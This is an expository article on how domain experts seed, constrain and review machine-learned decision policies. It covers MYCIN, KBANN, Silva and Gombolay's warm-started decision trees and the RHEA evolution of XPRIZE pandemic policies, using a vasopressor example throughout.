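# Expert knowledge in machine-learned decision systems: how specialists seed, constrain and review learned policies

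## What a learned decision system is and where experts can intervene

A learned decision system is a computer program that predicts an outcome or picks an action using a function fitted to data. The function can range from a weighted sum of five measurements to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, and factories use them to adjust machinery. Two kinds of people shape them. The model builder chooses the data, the type of function and the training procedure. The domain expert, such as a clinician or a plant operator, knows the field where the system will run, including things that the data show poorly or not at all. For example, a hospital's records may contain no case of a certain drug being given in pregnancy because every physician there knows to avoid it.

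### Prediction models and policies

When a patient's blood pressure falls in intensive care, clinicians usually give fluid through a vein first. If the pressure stays low, they may start a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They monitor the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

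A prediction model maps a case to a probability or score, on which someone then acts. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) sets up such a model, which takes two hours of mean arterial pressure readings and estimates the probability that clinicians will start one of seven circulation drugs in the following 15 minutes. A policy instead maps a situation to an action, so given the same readings it would output "start the drug" or "wait".

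A prediction model becomes a policy when someone adds a cut-off, for example by starting the drug whenever the predicted probability passes 0.5. The model has learned when clinicians start the drug, which is not the same as when patients benefit from it, so the policy reproduces their habits as well as their skill. The time window also matters. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) uses a window of 24 hours instead of 15 minutes. Predicting that a patient will need a vasopressor within 24 hours helps with planning but doesn't determine what to do now.

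### Four ways to train

Most prediction models come from supervised learning, which fits a function to cases with known answers. Each training case pairs inputs (the readings) with a label (drug started or not). A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss.

Imitation trains a policy by the same procedure, using the actions that a demonstrator took in each situation as the labels. It is usually called distillation when the demonstrator is a program or another model. Imitation is attractive because it needs no definition of success, but a small error can put the patient in a state that the demonstrator always prevented, so the model has no example to copy.

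A reinforcement learning system learns from the consequences of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) describes the standard formalism, in which the system meets a state s (the patient's measurements), takes an action a, receives a reward R and moves to a new state. The value of a policy π is the expected sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay: V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Policy-search methods adjust the policy directly, without these estimates. In medicine, the reward is hard to choose. Survival is the obvious choice, but *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical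 Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) points out that tolerability, cost and quality of life also matter, and that short-term and long-term reward can conflict.

Evolutionary search is a form of policy search that keeps a population of candidate policies. It scores each one, discards the poor performers, makes altered or recombined copies of the rest, and repeats this for many generations. It is often slower than methods that can calculate which way to adjust each parameter. But because it needs only a score for each policy, it also works on policies with no smoothly adjustable parameters, such as a rule set, which is a list of IF-THEN statements that a person can read.

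### Expert systems and the knowledge bottleneck

Early medical decision programs involved no training. The best known, MYCIN, began at Stanford in 1972 and advised physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, from the builders' own account, describes its two main parts, a knowledge base made up mostly of IF-THEN rules and an inference engine, a general program that chains the rules together. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, prints a typical rule: if the culture came from the blood, the organism is a gram-negative rod and the patient's defences are weak, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The engine worked backwards from a question, such as which organism was present, to the rules that could answer it, and asked the physician for the facts those rules required. Both the rule and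 the 0.6 came from an expert's judgement.

Getting such rules out of experts proved slow. Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work on these systems, called this "the bottleneck problem" and explained that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Experts can handle a case but only partly describe how they do it. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter by the MYCIN group, describes the routine. The expert told an engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer edited the knowledge base, re-ran old cases and took any new failures back to the expert. The expert then tried fresh cases until another failure occurred, and they repeated the process.

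The group had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. Some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they needed them to judge how strong a new rule should be. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the group had no tool for reaching a consensus when experts thought in different concepts, so it settled for having one person, a knowledge base "czar", keep the rules coherent. For many tasks, there is no human expert to interview, according to *learning linear causal models*.

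Systems for narrow problems could take less time to build. PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, had 55 rules after less than 50 hours of work with its expert. CLOT, a program for bleeding disorders, had 63 rules. Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that a third-year medical student supplied its initial expertise in a short time. They postponed the "arduous task" of bringing that expertise up to a specialist's standard.

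Learning from data made it possible to avoid the interviews, since hospital records already contained thousands of decisions and outcomes. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes how clinical decision support moved from hand-coded alerts to logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees), and then to neural networks. The newer methods also had an advantage in upkeep. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025) contrasts learned models, which can improve with more data, with rule bases, which experts must revise by hand. Somebody still has to collect the data and retrain the learned model, however.

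It is less certain how far the bottleneck explains the decline of expert systems. *Knowledge Acquisition* gives it as the main reason they never became ubiquitous. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's builders blamed mostly logistics and human engineering for keeping their program out of clinics. For each consultation, users had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about data already stored on other computers in the same building. The group never carried out its planned trial on the wards and retired the knowledge base in 1978. A learned model that needed the same typed input would probably have fared no better.

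A physician could read a MYCIN rule and dispute it, but many learned models have no comparable rules to read. These models can also learn a pattern that is true of the records but dangerous to act on. One model, for example, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

### Before, during and after training

Experts can act on a learned system before, during or after training. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) uses a finer division, in which knowledge enters the training data, the set of functions the learner can choose from, the learning algorithm or the finished model. A practical way to distinguish the methods is by what happens to the expert's view when the data conflict with it.

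One written rule for the vasopressor decision is to start or increase the drug if MAP is below 65 mmHg despite fluids. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) included this rule in a list of guidelines used to steer a language model while the model generated training examples.

In seeding, the builder sets up the policy to follow the rule exactly before training begins. Training may then change any part of the policy. It might settle on a threshold of 60 mmHg for some patients and 70 for others, and the original threshold may disappear entirely. Von Rueden and colleagues describe an early seeding technique, the knowledge-based neural network, which translates each rule into neurons and connection weights, perturbs the weights slightly and then trains the network as usual.

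Constraining keeps the rule in force during training. The policy can learn freely about patients above 65 mmHg, but below that the rule limits or biases its choices.

Review comes after training. For example, the finished policy might contain a rule to start the drug when heart rate exceeds 110, whatever the blood pressure. A clinician might object that pain or fever also raises the heart rate, and remove the rule or add a condition on MAP. Because reviewers respond to what the learner produced, they can correct mistakes that nobody thought to forbid, provided they notice them.

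### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a limit that the trained system cannot break. For the vasopressor policy, the builder could remove "wait" from the available actions whenever MAP is below 65 mmHg after fluids. The builder could also restrict the shape of the function so that a lower MAP never makes the policy favor the drug less. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) traces such shape constraints in medicine back to rule learners of the early 2000s. A filter that blocks forbidden actions from the finished model is also a hard constraint, even though it is added after training, because no amount of data can override it.

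A soft constraint charges a price for disagreement. In the form that von Rueden and colleagues give, training minimises a sum of three terms:

total loss = λ₁ × (misfit to the labels) + λ₂ × (complexity of the model) + λ₃ × (violation of the expert's knowledge)

If complexity is ignored and λ₁ is set to 1, a policy that always follows the 65 mmHg rule might have a misfit of 100, while one that breaks the rule for 30 patients fits the records better, with a misfit of 94. If each breach adds a penalty of 0.1, the rule-breaking policy totals 97 and is preferred. With a penalty of 0.5 per breach, its total rises to 109 and the rule-following policy is preferred. The weight λ₃ therefore determines how much the expert's view counts, and the model builder usually sets it.

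A large enough dataset will outweigh the penalty only if the penalty is a fixed amount for the whole model. If each breach adds to the penalty, doubling the number of similar patients doubles both the gain in fit and the total penalty.

Hard constraints are attractive where an error could kill, but they depend on accurate wording. The same list of guidelines defines septic shock as being on a vasopressor with MAP below 65 mmHg and lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) above 2 mmol/L. The 2016 international definition instead counts patients who need the drug to keep MAP at 65 or above. Under the list's version, a patient whose vasopressor is working no longer counts as having septic shock. Data could correct this error in a seed, but in a hard constraint it would remain until a person found it.

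### What experts can supply

Expert knowledge comes in several forms, and the form largely settles where it can enter.

| Form | Example for the vasopressor policy | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant variables | Use MAP, lactate and urine output; ignore the bed number | Choice of inputs before training |
| Direction of an effect | Lower MAP never makes the drug less advisable, other things equal | Hard or soft constraint |
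| Threshold | 65 mmHg | Seed or constraint |
| Forbidden action | Never raise the dose when MAP is already far above target | Hard constraint |
| Whole policy | A written sepsis protocol | Seed |
| Judgement on a case | "This patient needed the drug an hour earlier" | Training label, or review |

Choosing the input variables is in effect a hard constraint, although it looks like the mildest of these interventions, because a model cannot use data it never receives. A model given only mean arterial pressure, for example, cannot learn that lactate matters.

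Directions and thresholds are often used together. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) uses the standard bands for triglycerides, a blood fat: healthy below 150 mg/dL, mildly high to 199, high to 499 and very high beyond that. It then represents the expert's reasoning as a monotone function, one whose output never falls as an input rises. The direction is usually safer to impose than the thresholds. Few clinicians doubt that very low blood pressure is worse than low blood pressure, but a threshold of 65 mmHg would separate patients at 64 and 66, who differ little.

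### Measuring the result

A model can do perfectly on its training cases by memorising them, so builders measure its performance on a test set of cases kept out of training. This practice predates modern machine learning. PUFF's rules came from 100 cases, and its makers checked them on 150 others. External validation is stricter because it uses data from a place or period that wasn't used to build the model. Randomly splitting one hospital's records puts the same monitors, staff and drug protocols in both the training and test sets, so a model that has only learned patterns specific to that hospital will still pass.

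AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients who later needed a vasopressor, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two who didn't. The model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

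The F1 score measures how well a model makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will need the drug, and the model flags 80 patients, 40 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 40/80 = 0.5. Its recall, the share of patients needing the drug that it flags, is 40/50 = 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. Accuracy would mislead here because a model that never flags anyone has an F1 of zero but is right about 950 patients, the same number as this model.

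F1 also depends on how common the positive cases are. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* kept the natural ratio of positive to negative cases, while *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* matched 1,000 patients who received a vasopressor with 1,000 who did not. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the model in the example would have an F1 of about 0.87 if its recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, and its AUC would not change.

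Both measures need a correct answer for every case, but that answer is often missing for a policy. The records contain what clinicians did and what followed, but not what would have followed had they waited another hour. Offline evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would perform, has to account for these missing outcomes.

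## Starting a learner from one expert's rules

To start a learner from a written rule, the builder has to turn the rule into numbers that training can adjust. A computer can apply "if mean arterial pressure is below 65, give the drug" as written, but the test is either true or false, and most training methods work by small corrections. The builder therefore usually replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, so that the test can be slightly more or less true.

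### Rules as units and weights

The best-known early method of starting a learner from an expert's rules is the knowledge-based neural network. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes a program called KBANN that gives each conclusion in a rule set its own unit in a network. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

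KBANN gives a weight of 4 to each condition that must hold and −4 to each condition that must not. The threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must hold. For the rule "start the drug if pressure is low and the patient has had fluids, unless the patient is bleeding", P is 2, so the threshold is 6. When the rule applies, the weighted inputs add up to 8 and the unit's output is σ(8 − 6), or 0.88. If any condition fails, the sum is at most 4 and the output is at most 0.12. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN sets the threshold to 2, so that any one of them is enough.

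At this point the network classifies cases exactly as the rules do. KBANN then adds inputs that the expert considers relevant but the rules leave out, and connects them with weights close to zero. These inputs have almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen their connections. Training uses ordinary backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. Towell and Shavlik had to replace the usual squared error with cross-entropy, because a seeded network's outputs start close to 0 or 1. Squared error hardly corrects such outputs even when they are wrong, while cross-entropy keeps the correction large.

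### The DNA promoter test

Their main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA just before genes. Half of the 106 test sequences, each 57 letters long, were promoters. A colleague, Michiel Noordewier, took the rules from the biological literature. The rules required exact matches at two sites where an enzyme binds, plus a pattern related to the DNA's shape, which they called "conformation". None of the sequences met all the conditions, so the rules rejected them all and were right half the time.

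The same rules were useful as a seed. In its first test, in 1990, the group trained on 105 sequences, tested on the remaining one and repeated this for every sequence. The seeded network made 4 errors, an ordinary network made 8 and a biologist's hand-built method made 12. The advantage was largest with small training sets, where Towell and Shavlik found that the seeded network's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. The gap shrank to about four points with all the training data. The seeded network needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, and the ordinary one needed more than 50.

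A difference of four errors in 106 is small, and *Empirical learning aided by weak domain knowledge* (2010) later found almost no difference, with 93.70% correct for KBANN and 93.45% for an ordinary network. Towell and Shavlik's second task had more data, with 3,190 DNA sequences that might contain a splice junction (a point where the cell cuts out superfluous material). The seeded network was again well ahead with few examples, but about two points behind with the largest training set. One explanation they offer is that the rules kept the network from reaching a solution very different from the one the rules describe.

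Further experiments tested which part of the seed mattered. Networks with the same connections as the seeded network but random weights did no better than ordinary networks. Networks that favoured the inputs named in the rules, without the rest of the structure, got only part of the benefit, so the full gain required both the favoured inputs and that structure.

Reversed conditions in the rules did more damage than irrelevant ones. When Towell and Shavlik reversed 30% of the conditions, the seeded network performed worse than an ordinary one. It still outperformed the ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones, presumably because training can shrink a useless weight more easily than it can reverse a wrong one. They advise experts to include anything that might help, but add that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

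### A decision tree that can learn from rewards

KBANN needs labelled examples, which are often unavailable for treatment policies. Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to learning from rewards. Their method starts with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in actions. A person writes the tree in this method, but language models can now turn plain advice into a similar structure.

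Each test becomes a node with the value

D = σ(α(w·x − c)),

where x is the list of measurements, w determines which measurements the test uses, c is the threshold and α is the steepness of the curve. D is the degree to which the test is true, and 1 − D the degree to which it is false. Each leaf, or end point of the tree, holds a weight for every action. At the start, the expert's chosen action has a weight of 1 and the others have 0.

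This tree sends a case down every path at once, where an ordinary tree would choose only one. Each leaf is weighted by the product of the node values along its path, and the policy adds up the weighted leaves to get a probability for each action.

For the vasopressor rule, the node could be σ(0.5 × (65 − pressure)). To leave some room for exploration, let the leaf for low pressure give the drug with probability 0.9 and the other leaf with probability 0.1. At a pressure of 60 mmHg, the node's value is σ(2.5), or about 0.92, so the probability of giving the drug is

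0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 ≈ 0.84.

Silva and Gombolay's general formula then applies a softmax, which rescales the totals into probabilities and would lower this figure to about 0.66. Their worked example omits the softmax, as does this one.

The seeded policy therefore only approximates the rule. It gives the drug with probability 0.60 at 64 mmHg and 0.40 at 66, whereas the written rule always gives it at 64 and never at 66. The policy may be closer to how clinicians think about two such similar patients. But even at 40 mmHg, it withholds the drug one time in ten. Such randomness lets the learner discover better actions in a game, but at the bedside it would mean leaving a very sick patient untreated at random. A steeper curve and leaf values of 1 and 0 would follow the rule more exactly but leave the learner less to explore.

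### What one update changes

A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Its basic step for any adjustable number θ is

change in θ = η × A × ∂(log P)/∂θ,

where P is the probability of the action taken, A is how much better than expected the result was, and η is the step size.

Suppose the policy gives the drug at 60 mmHg, the result is one unit of reward worse than expected (A = −1), and η is 0.1. If the method adjusts the leaf probabilities directly, the numbers change as follows:

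| Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the drug in the low-pressure leaf | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Probability of the drug in the other leaf | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Steepness | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Threshold, mmHg | 65 | 64.997 |
| Overall probability of the drug at 60 mmHg | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The threshold hardly moves, because shifting it by 1 mmHg would change the probability by only about 0.03. After two more such results in a row, the policy would give the drug at 60 mmHg less than half the time, even though the threshold would still be 64.99. A clinician who checked only the threshold would conclude that the rule was unchanged.

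Real training is more gradual than this. Silva and Gombolay used proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that learns from batches of decisions and discourages large changes in a single update.

### How the tree can grow

Training can move the threshold in a tree with one test, but the tree can't express "low pressure matters more when lactate is high", because that requires a second test. KBANN has the same difficulty. *Connectionist Theory Refinement* points out that KBANN's training can change the conditions of existing rules but can't create new rules, since it adds no units.

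Silva and Gombolay's solution is to train two trees. The smaller one, which starts as the expert's tree, chooses the actions. In the larger one, a new test with two leaves replaces each original leaf, and the new tests and leaves start with random values. After each episode (one complete run of the task), the program updates both trees and compares their leaves by entropy, a measure of indecision that is 0.69 for an even choice between two actions and 0 for a certain one. If an old leaf's entropy exceeds the combined entropy of the two new leaves by more than 0.1, the new test and its leaves replace the old leaf in the smaller tree.

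Suppose training has left the low-pressure leaf at 0.5, because the drug helped some of these patients and harmed others. The larger tree has developed a test that separates patients by lactate, with leaves at 0.95 and 0.05. Each new leaf has an entropy of about 0.20, or 0.40 in total, so the smaller tree adopts the lactate test. The larger tree then grows another random layer at that point. This comparison measures only how decisive the leaves are, so a confident but harmful split would also pass, and only later rewards could correct it.

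### Games, StarCraft and wildfires

Silva and Gombolay tested the method on two standard exercises from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. In cart pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in lunar lander it lands a small spacecraft. They also used two tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II: a short battle in which three soldiers hunt enemy creatures called zerglings, and a simplified version of the full game. One of the researchers wrote the starting rules.

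To find out what the seed contributed, they also started trees at random, switched off growth, and reversed the sign of some of the seed's numbers. The average rewards, in thousands, were:

| Starting tree | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 449 ± 15 | 86 ± 33 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| Expert's rules, no growth | 415 ± 27 | 49 ± 20 | 8.8 ± 1.5 |
| Random | 401 ± 26 | 55 ± 19 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |
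| About 5% reversed | 426 ± 30 | 50 ± 22 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
| About 10% reversed | 369 ± 28 | 45 ± 22 | 5.9 ± 1.2 |
| About 15% reversed | 424 ± 29 | 45 ± 22 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |

The seed mattered most in the zergling battle, where a random tree learned almost nothing useful and even a damaged seed did much better. Cart pole is easy enough that the start made little difference. Silva and Gombolay conclude that the method tolerates a poor seed in the two Gym tasks, but in lunar lander, reversing about 5% of the numbers lowered the reward to roughly that of a random start. The ranges overlap, though, and the averages come from only five runs.

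The most striking result came from the full StarCraft game. Training raised the seeded tree's win rate from 14.1% to 100% against the weakest built-in opponent, and from 10.7% to 26% against the "hard" one. None of the other learners won a game after 5,000 episodes, even against the weakest opponent.

One of those learners, LOKI, began by imitating the same expert rules and then switched to reinforcement learning. Learners often start with imitation, as the Go program AlphaGo did with human games. In the zergling battle, LOKI matched the rules but didn't improve on them. In the full game, it won no games, while the untrained rules won about one in seven against the weakest opponent. LOKI had evidently failed to copy them. Another learner, DJINN, took the shape of its network from the expert's tree but had to learn the tests in it, and it also won no games. This agrees with Towell and Shavlik's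 finding that structure without weights isn't enough.

Some of the gap with imitation may come from the type of model rather than from the way it received the rules. LOKI used a standard neural network, and Silva and Gombolay report that they found no standard network of this type that succeeded on either StarCraft task.

Their last experiment tested whether people without special training could write a useful seed. Fifteen participants aged 21 to 29, mostly computer science students, spent about 45 minutes each on a simulation in which two drones follow two wildfires. Each participant built a decision tree by choosing from ready-made tests, such as whether a fire was to the west, and four directions of movement. The reward was the negative of the distance to the fires, so values closer to zero were better. Before training, the median reward was −23 for the participants' policies and −87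 for random trees. After training, it was −7.9 for the participants' policies and −52 for the random trees.

Training significantly improved the participants' policies, so the participants had not simply supplied the finished answer. The ready-made tests helped them considerably, though, because whoever wrote the tests had already decided what was relevant. Some participants also made mistakes. One, describing the finished policy aloud, sent the drone east when its target was to the west. A learner that can revise its seed might correct such an error.

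### From simulators to patients

None of these tasks involved a clinician or a patient, and they had several advantages that a hospital lacks. A simulator can run thousands of episodes, and a lost game harms nobody. In the full StarCraft game, Silva and Gombolay checked each update and undid it if the chance of winning had fallen. A hospital can't replay the same patients to test an update. The rewards were also simple, such as a win or a distance, whereas the effect of a vasopressor may take days to appear and depends on everything else the patient receives.

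The method also handled only discrete actions and inputs with a clear meaning. Silva and Gombolay left continuous outputs, such as drug doses, and unstructured inputs, such as images, for future work. Their results make it plausible that a clinician's protocol would help a treatment policy learn faster in a good simulator, but don't establish that the resulting policy would be safe or that it would learn equally well from hospital records. The method also starts from one person's rules, which leaves open how to combine policies from experts who disagree.

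### Whether the seed survives training

Training a seeded learner may erase the expert's knowledge. *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* raises this risk for KBANN and similar systems, and *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) states that KBANN often corrupts its initial rules. If so, the starting policy that a clinician approved may no longer exist when the system goes into use.

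Training can discard rules. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik translated a trained promoter network back into rules and found that it no longer used the conformation rules, a large part of the original set. Training had also loosened the other rules, so that a sequence no longer had to match every letter.

Losing the conformation rules was probably an improvement in this case. EITHER, a program that edits rules directly without a neural network, dropped them too. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the biological hypothesis behind the rules was weaker than its supporters had thought. A rule may disappear because training corrected the expert's error, or because the training data lacked the cases in which the rule matters, as with the drug that physicians never give in pregnancy. The trained model alone doesn't show which happened, so someone who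 knows the field has to review the missing rules.

Training can change the content of an expert's rules more than their overall structure. *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* argues that KBANN is unlikely to fundamentally reorganise a set of rules, because it changes the initial network in small steps. Training could therefore keep an expert's poor choice of intermediate concepts but lose a sound threshold.

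Silva and Gombolay measured the drift in their own trees as the average squared difference between the starting and current numbers, and report that finished policies "change and deviate from the original throughout training". In the full StarCraft game, trees with fewer nodes stayed closer to the seed while still improving, and seeds with too many parameters often got worse quickly. The measure is easy to compute but hard to interpret. In the vasopressor example, lowering a leaf from 0.9 to 0.4 would reverse the treatment of most patients with low pressure, while moving the threshold from 65 to 64 would affect very few, even though its squared difference is larger. A more informative measure is how often the seed and the trained policy choose different actions on the same cases, with a separate count for rare cases where an error would be serious.

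Builders can also make the seed harder to erase. Towell and Shavlik describe an optional penalty for moving a weight ω away from its starting value ω₀:

penalty = λ × (ω − ω₀)² / (1 + (ω − ω₀)²), summed over all weights.

The penalty for a single weight is λ/2 after a move of 1 and 0.9λ after a move of 3, and it never reaches λ. Once a weight has moved a long way, moving it further adds almost nothing to the penalty, so strong evidence can still overturn a rule. The reported experiments didn't use this penalty.

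Another approach is to keep the expert's rules unchanged while the model learns. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* describes a 1993 method by Fletcher and Obradovic that adds new units to a rule-based system, so that it can learn new rules without corrupting the old ones. KBANN can also freeze chosen rules, called "definitional", by keeping their weights fixed throughout training. A frozen rule is a hard constraint, so the network must keep it even if the data do not support it, as would have happened if Towell and Shavlik had frozen the conformation rules.

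## Combining the policies of many experts

The simplest ways to combine policies written by several experts are to average their recommendations or to pick one expert for each kind of case. Averaging works poorly when the parts of a plan depend on each other. If one clinician relies on fluid to raise a patient's blood pressure and another relies on a vasopressor, combining half of each plan may work less well than following either one in full. Picking one expert avoids this problem, but the combined policy can then recommend only what at least one expert proposed for that case.

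Evolutionary search breaks policies into pieces and builds new ones from them. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* with a method called RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI). They tested it on an invented problem and then on policies that teams around the world had written for the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Define, gather, distill, evolve

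The first step in RHEA is to define what a policy can observe (the context), what it can do and which outcomes count. The builders also need a predictor, a model that estimates the outcomes of an action in a given context, because evolution scores thousands of candidate policies, too many to try in the real world.

Each expert then gives the builders a policy, written as a program that takes the agreed inputs and returns the agreed actions. The program can contain anything from a few decision rules to a full epidemiological model, and the expert doesn't have to share the data behind it.

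Evolution can't swap parts between a list of rules and an epidemiological model, so the next step is to distill every submission into the same form. The builders train one neural network per submission to copy it. They run the expert's program on many questions and choose the network's weights θ to minimise the average difference between the two sets of answers:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) × Σ ‖π(q) − π̂(κ(q, π(q), φ); θ)‖₁

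Here π is the expert's policy, π̂ is the network's copy, and each of the n questions q asks what a particular region should do over a particular period. The function κ turns a question into the network's inputs, which include case numbers during the period. Those numbers depend on the expert's measures, so the predictor φ has to supply them. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. If the expert sets three measures at levels 3, 2 and 0 and the network gives 2.5, 2 and 1, the difference is 1.5. Towell and Shavlik wrote an expert's rules directly into a network's weights, whereas distillation only imitates the expert's choices. Distillation therefore works even when nobody can read the program, but the copy may be inexact.

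Finally, the builders evolve the copies. Crossover makes a child from two parent networks by taking some weights from each, and mutation changes some of the child's weights at random. Two networks can store similar behaviour in different units, so a child may perform worse than both parents. Selection then gives the better policies a greater chance of reproducing.

Stricter pandemic measures reduce infections but cost more, so "better" needs a definition that covers both outcomes. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. A policy with a cost of 10 and 5,000 predicted cases dominates one with a cost of 12 and 6,000 cases, but not one with a cost of 6 and 9,000 cases. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. RHEA outputs a whole front, and a decision-maker can choose a policy from it according to the cost they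 will accept.

### Two specialists and a generalist

In the invented problem, a policy chooses a set of interventions for each context. The cost is the number of interventions, and only a few sets have any benefit:

| Context | Interventions | Benefit | Cost | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | First specialist |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 | Nobody |
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 3 | 6 | Nobody |
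| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 | Second specialist |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | 4 | 6 | Nobody |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 | 5 | Nobody |
| Any | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 4 | Generalist |

Every other set has a benefit of zero, even if it contains one of these sets plus something extra.

A mixture of experts chooses which expert to follow in each context, so it can use the specialists in contexts 1 and 2 and the generalist elsewhere. This gives a total benefit of 7 at a cost of 25 over the seven contexts that the generalist covers. The mixture can't do better, because the second specialist recommends nothing in context 1, so interventions 3 to 5 are never available there. A weighted ensemble is even more limited, because it applies one blend of experts everywhere. If it gives both the first specialist and the generalist enough weight to act, it prescribes all six of their interventions in context 1, where that set is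 worthless.

Crossover can move the second specialist's interventions into context 1, which raises the benefit there from 1 to 2. A mutation that adds intervention 6 raises it to 3. Copying the result into context 2 gives a benefit of 4. Removing intervention 5, which is now redundant, raises that to 5 and lowers the cost by 1. With the generalist's plan in the other five contexts, the total benefit is 13 at a cost of 31.

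Evolution from a random start rarely finds these sets. In context 3, only one set works, out of 1,024 possible sets with 10 interventions or about 10¹⁵ with 50. Adding the right interventions one at a time brings no reward until the set contains all four and nothing else. Meyerson and colleagues relate this to theory about NSGA-II, the selection algorithm they used for the pandemic policies. On a simpler benchmark, the known upper limit on its search time grows with nᵏ, where n is the size of the problem and k is roughly the number of changes that must happen together. If k is 4, going from 10 to 50 interventions multiplies that limit by 625. Expert policies make k smaller by supplying sets that already work.

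In experiments, RHEA found the complete Pareto front in all 100 trials at every problem size. Evolution from random policies was unreliable with 10 interventions and got much worse as the number of interventions grew. A leading reinforcement learning method for conflicting goals found even less of the front. But Meyerson and colleagues designed the problem to contain the interactions that RHEA can exploit, and parts of the three experts' policies fit together exactly. The example shows how recombination can work, but not how often real experts' policies fit together so well.

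### The pandemic experiment

The real policies came from the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, which the prize organisation XPRIZE ran with the technology company Cognizant, where Meyerson and colleagues work. According to Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*, teams first competed to predict case numbers, and the best forecasters then wrote policies in January and February 2021. The challenge drew 102 teams from 23 countries, and the second phase produced 169 policies.

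Each policy set daily levels in 235 countries and regions for 12 interventions, including school closures, limits on gatherings, testing and masks. The cost was the sum of these levels and could range from 0 to 34. A single region has about 10⁶²⁰ possible 90-day plans.

Meyerson and colleagues distilled each policy into a network that took the previous 21 days of cases per 100,000 residents and set the next day's levels. Ten 90-day periods in every region gave them 212,400 input-output pairs per network (which implies 236 regions). To check the networks, they ranked the original policies by predicted cases and by cost, and compared those rankings with the networks' rankings. The rank correlation was about 0.7 for both, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They attribute much of the disagreement to policies that score so similarly that their order changes easily. Some experts had also used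 data that the networks never received.

The 169 networks and 31 random ones formed a starting population of 200. Evolution ran for 100 generations in each of 10 independent trials. The task was to plan the 90 days from 12 February 2021 for the 20 regions with the most deaths. For comparison, the group ran the same search from 200 random networks and also scored the distilled networks without evolving them.

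| Metric | What it measures | RHEA's result |
|---|---|---|
| Domination rate | Share of the distilled experts' front that the new front dominates | About 75% |
| Empirical preference | Share of governments' actual cost levels at which the closest policy on the combined front comes from this method | Nearly 100% |
| Uniform preference | The same share if every cost from 0 to 34 is equally likely | Highest |
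| Maximum case reduction | Largest fall in predicted cases, at no extra cost, compared with the distilled experts | Highest |
| Hypervolume improvement | Extra area of the cost-and-cases chart that the front dominates, compared with the distilled experts | Highest |

Evolution from scratch found some policies that beat the distilled experts, but it did worse than RHEA on every metric. Its schedules also varied widely in pattern, while RHEA's mostly extended patterns that the best submissions shared.

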